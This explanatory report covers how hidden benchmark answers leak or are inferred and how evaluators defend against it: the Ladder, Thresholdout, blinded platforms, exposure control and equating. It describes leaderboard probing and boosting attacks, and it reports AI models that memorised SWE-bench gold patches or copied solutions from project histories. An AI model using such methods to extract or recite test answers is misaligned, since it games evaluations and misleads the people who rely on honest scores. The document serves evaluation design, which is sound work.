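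| Feedback on an answer of ten options | Most it can reveal | Answers needed to be sure of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | at least 30 |
| Coverage | 3.46 bits | at least 9 |
| A verdict on each option | 10 bits | at most 4 |

If the grader gives a verdict on each option, four answers of ten options each are enough to test all 40 candidates. Weighted scores can also reveal more than a plain coverage score. If the ten weights were 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every combination of matches would give a different total, so one score could carry up to 10 bits of information.

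In the longest reinforcement learning runs in *Rubric Dropout*, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of two passes, giving 32 scores per prompt. For the list of 10 options, 32 coverage scores could carry up to 111 bits, almost four times what is needed to identify the list. Even if the pool had 1,000 candidates, the minimum number of scores needed to identify the list would rise only to 23.

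This calculation gives an upper limit on the information in the scores, but it doesn't show that training recovers the list. The 16 answers to a prompt usually resemble one another, so their scores contain much of the same information. Training also makes small changes to a model that is learning from thousands of prompts at once, which is a poor way to work out one particular list.

An evaluator could report only the average over many cases, but a developer can still find the coverage on one case by leaving the others blank. If a test has 100 cases, an average of 0.004 means that the coverage on that case was 0.4. Rounding the average to two decimal places would hide this, at least from a developer who tries it only once.

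### Reporting only clear improvements

Rounding doesn't stop an attack that uses more submissions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied prediction contests on Kaggle, a website where teams guess hidden labels and see their score on a public leaderboard after each submission. Their attack takes no skill, because the participant just submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that got at least half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept set is slightly better than chance on the scored labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

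Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The final submission scored well above chance on the leaderboard but only at chance on the other 8,000 labels. According to their theorem, the attack still works if the site rounds its scores to increments of about 1.6 percentage points.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the last reported one by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. Here is an invented example in which a developer submits five versions of an agent and the margin is 0.05:

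| Version | Average coverage on the hidden lists | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The developer learns that version 4 is a real improvement, but can't tell whether version 2 beat version 3. The attack depends on seeing small differences like that one. With a margin of 0.05, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, no matter how many versions the developer submits.

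Blum and Hardt proved that, for a suitable margin, the reported score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. With high probability, the error is at most about

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

up to a constant factor, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored items. With Kaggle's usual method, the attack can push the error up to around √(k ÷ n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that figure by ten but hardly changes the Ladder's bound, because k appears only inside a logarithm. They also showed that no method can guarantee an error below roughly √(log k ÷ n).

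The proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that the score on each item has a fixed range. The proof covers only the best submission, so the other submissions may have no accurate score. The simplest form of the Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

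For option lists, the independent items would have to be cases rather than options, because the same people chose the options on each list to go together. For 100 submissions and a 95% chance of an error no larger than 0.1, the theorem's formula requires tens of thousands of cases, but the Reddit dataset of Kostiuk and colleagues has 106.

The formula describes the worst case, and the Ladder may work with far fewer items. In the simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, it kept the error within the range expected from chance, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to exploit it. They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions and got almost the same order. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is exploiting the scores.

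The Ladder suits a leaderboard or a developer's occasional checks. It wouldn't work as a training reward, because most answers in a group would get the same score and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

### Checking for overfitting with a reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) took a different approach in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, which deals with reusing a holdout, the data an analyst sets aside to check results. Each check influences what the analyst tries next, so after many checks the results start to fit the holdout too.

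They demonstrated this by simulating an analyst who had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into one predictor. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, although no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but stands between the analyst and the holdout:

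1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's average score.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training result. The analyst already knew this number, so the only news is that it holds up.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
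5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so the analyst can't locate it exactly. Here is how it might work when a developer can see the practice lists and only the evaluator can see the hidden lists. The example uses a threshold of 0.04 and leaves out the threshold's noise.

| Version of the agent | Practice lists | Hidden lists | Answer | Budget left |
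|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 2 |

Version 3 improved by 0.13 on the practice lists but by only 0.02 on the hidden ones, so most of its gain probably came from learning the practice lists. The developer uses one unit of budget to find this out.

With a probability the evaluator chooses in advance, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a set tolerance of the true average. The number of holdout items this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so a developer can make an enormous number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the budget has to stay below roughly the square of the number of items.

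Like the Ladder, Thresholdout assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from one population and that scores have a fixed range. It also assumes that the analyst has no other access to the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with Thresholdout, it prevented the overfitting, though they used looser settings than the proof requires.

The theorem doesn't require the training data to resemble the holdout, but in practice the resemblance matters because the budget is limited. If a language model wrote the practice lists and experts wrote the hidden ones, the two averages might differ for every version of the agent. Each check would then use up budget even if the agent hadn't memorised anything. Having similar authors write both sets would avoid this, but an agent that had learned those authors' habits would do equally well on both, and the method wouldn't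 detect it.

### Bringing the agent to the list

Neither method helps if someone copies the hidden lists. In most tests, the organisers send out the cases and participants send back answers. TIRA, a platform for running shared tests, has participants send in their software instead. According to *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015), the organisers publish the training data with its answers, but only the submitted software can read the test data, inside a secure environment. The organisers' own program then calculates the scores. Organisers of tests on digital text forensics have used TIRA since 2012.

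*The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (2018) describes a contest to detect misleading headlines on Twitter. The organisers published 19,538 tweets for training and kept 18,979 on the TIRA platform. TIRA also stores the submitted systems in working order, so the organisers can run them again on new data if the systems' authors agree.

Hiding the test data is less useful if the answers are available elsewhere. This was a problem for a 2017 contest on detecting vandalism in Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit, because Wikidata's full edit history is public and shows which edits other users undid. According to *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017), the organisers' server sent the edits in chronological order and held back new ones until the contestants' software had scored those it already had, so the software couldn't look ahead in the stream for the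 answers.

That wouldn't stop a system that had learned the answers beforehand. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023), which describes an extension of TIRA for search systems, warns that developers may have trained language models on public test data, by mistake or deliberately. A model trained on the Reddit replies behind an option list still has that knowledge inside the secure environment. Blinding works best for material that nobody has published in any form.

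Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded platforms for the fact lists in their experiment, and give TREC's Auto-Judge track, which uses TIRA, as an example. For option lists, the main obstacle is that the companies behind the strongest agents run them on their own servers and rarely share a copy. An evaluator can keep the list private and do the grading itself, but it has to send the cases to the company, which could record them and ask its own experts what the options are. The platform also has to report a score, so it still needs a rule like the Ladder.

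### How Kaplan memorised an exam

An evaluator who expects a list to leak eventually can plan to replace it. Exam boards do this routinely, and in 1994 one of them learned how quickly a pool of questions can become known.

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a test for admission to graduate school, which about 400,000 people a year took in the 1990s. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs it, introduced a computerised version that adapted to each person's ability. It drew questions from a pool and reused them for later test-takers.

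Kaplan, a test-preparation company, suspected that people could memorise the pool. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, it sent 22 expert test-takers to nine cities to memorise as many questions as they could. The same questions came up so often that the group could reconstruct much of the test. The Daily Bruin (1995) put the share at 75%, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the work took only a few weeks.

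ETS suspended the computerised test until 3 January. It told reporters that it had no evidence of students cheating in this way (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). It then greatly reduced the test's availability (The Dartmouth, *Computerized GRE halted*, 1995).

ETS also postponed the end of the paper version from 1997 to 1999. According to the Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), ETS said it wanted to offer more flexibility, while Kaplan said its own investigation had caused the delay.

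ETS also sued Kaplan. In 1998 Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). In *ETS and Test Cheating*, FairTest, an organisation critical of standardised testing, describes a deposition in which the president of ETS acknowledged that in November 1994 one or two people with good memories could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. She was also concerned about how much the tests taken by Kaplan's people had overlapped.

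The settlement applied only to Kaplan. In 2002 ETS found that students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had been posting memorised GRE questions online, and that an unknown number of students had greatly improved their verbal scores. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that ETS was still reusing questions and giving the test six days a week.

The overlap matters because it adds up quickly. If a question appears in 20% of tests, the chance that at least one of 22 people sees it is 1 − 0.8²² ≈ 99%. The chance is 68% if the question appears in 5% of tests, and 20% if it appears in 1%.

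### Limiting how often a question appears

An adaptive test tends to overuse its best questions. At each step, the program picks the question that would reveal the most about someone at the test-taker's current estimated ability, so it picks a few questions much more often than the rest.

In 1985, Sympson and Hetter described what became a standard method of exposure control. It separates choosing a question from showing it:

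P(shown) = P(chosen) × K

Here K is the probability that the program shows a question once it has chosen it. If r is the highest exposure rate the test designers will accept, then

K = 1 if P(chosen) ≤ r, and K = r ÷ P(chosen) otherwise

Suppose the limit is 20% and the program chooses question A in 60% of tests. K is then 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. Each time the program chooses A, it draws a random number to give A a one-in-three chance of being shown. If A isn't shown, the program sets it aside for that person and moves on to the next best question.

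This makes the program choose other questions more often. The program now passes over A in 40% of tests. If it always chooses question B instead, which it was already choosing in another 15%, B's rate rises to 55% and B needs a K of 0.36. Test designers therefore simulate thousands of tests, recalculate every K and repeat until no question exceeds the limit.

The limit r also determines the smallest possible pool, which is the test length divided by r. An evaluation with 50 cases and a limit of 20% needs a pool of at least 250 cases. If the limit is 5%, it needs at least 1,000.

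Exposure control transfers only partly to AI agents. A person leaves the exam remembering a few questions, but a company's server can record every case word for word the first time it arrives. Showing a case in 5% of evaluations instead of 50% therefore delays its first exposure to a given company but offers little protection afterwards. The method is more useful for keeping any one case out of some evaluations, so that a leak affects fewer scores. The evaluator still has to retire old cases and write new ones eventually.

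### Comparing scores on old and new tests

New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so a score of 0.62 on this year's test may not mean the same as 0.62 on last year's. Equating adjusts scores to make them comparable across versions. One common design puts some of the same questions in both versions. If this year's test-takers do better on the shared questions than last year's did, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

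The table below gives a simple example with invented coverage scores for two sets of option lists. Both sets include the same few cases, which the table shows separately. The last column assumes that these shared cases have leaked to this year's agents.

| | No leak | Shared cases leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agents on the shared cases | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This year's agents on the shared cases | 0.55 | 0.65 |
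| Apparent improvement | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Last year's agents on the old set | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| This year's agents on the old set (estimate) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| This year's agents on the new set | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Correction to scores on the new set | +0.03 | +0.13 |

Without a leak, this year's agents score 0.03 lower on the new set than they probably would have on the old one, so the evaluator adds 0.03 to everyone's score. A leak greatly inflates the agents' scores on the shared cases, which makes the new set look much harder than it is and raises the correction to 0.13.

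Every agent gets the extra 0.10, including any that never saw the leaked cases. This makes the comparison with last year wrong, even though the new lists are still secret and every answer to them may be honest.

Shared questions are also the ones most likely to leak, because they have been in use longest. Retiring them sooner protects the new scores but makes comparison harder. Testers can look for shared questions that have suddenly become easier than the others and leave them out of the calculation. This catches a leak of one or two questions, but if all the shared questions leaked together, they would all become easier and the change would look like real progress.

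### Refreshed and semi-private AI tests

AI evaluators use several of these ideas. LiveBench, a general test of language models that began in 2024, takes questions from recent material such as maths competitions and news articles. Its creators planned to refresh the whole test about every six months. When a test changes gradually, consecutive versions share many questions, which makes results easier to compare but leaves those questions exposed for longer.

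ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, divides its puzzles by how widely it exposes them. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, so the companies' servers receive the puzzles but not the solutions. It keeps a private set for contests where entries run without internet access, much as on TIRA.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had no such protection. It consists of 500 programming problems from public projects, and hidden automated tests check each solution. The original fix for each problem, called the gold patch, is also public. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

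First, many of the automated tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.

The second reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the gold patch or details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of both the patch and the description when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and could have given hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for hints.

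The two faults make each other worse. A programmer who solves the problem from its description will probably choose another name for the function and fail, but a model that remembers the original fix will use the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An option list has the same weakness if it includes an odd entry that nobody could work out from the case, because that entry mostly rewards agents that have seen the list.

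OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solves 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, but reviewers named that as the main fault in only 9.4% of all problems. Models may have guessed what the other broken tests required, or may have already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions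 from the projects' histories.

SWE-bench Verified is still available, but Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI has called for new tests that experienced developers write for the purpose, and cites its own GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources.

### Replacing a list of options

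The easiest way to replace an option list is to keep the case and write another list for it, but the new list may repeat much of the old one. Of all the components listed by the two annotators of the Reddit threads, 64% appeared in both lists. If the lists were equally long, each would contain 82% of all the components, and an agent reciting one would cover about 78% of the other (0.64 ÷ 0.82). Lists by authors who work from different material would probably overlap less, but any one case has a limited number of sound options.

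New cases avoid this overlap but again make it hard to compare scores between versions of a test. AI evaluators have an advantage over exam boards here, because they can give the same agent both versions and reset it in between, whereas a person would remember the first sitting and get tired during the second. Evaluators can therefore measure the difference in difficulty without any shared cases.

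Open-weight models suit this because anyone can keep an exact copy and run it offline. Suppose an evaluator stores three of them before anyone writes either set of lists. The models later average 0.52 on the old set and 0.48 on the new one, so the new set is about 0.04 harder for them. None of the three can have trained on the lists, and running them on a platform like TIRA does not reveal the lists. If the evaluator instead used a recent model that had learned the old lists, the old set would look too easy and the correction would be too large.

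The comparison becomes less reliable as the stored models age. If the new lists contain many options that only a stronger agent would find, the three stored models will miss nearly all of them, and the new set will look harder than it is for the agents the evaluator wants to rank. Adding a newer model to them every year would help, as long as the evaluator stores it before writing the next set of lists.
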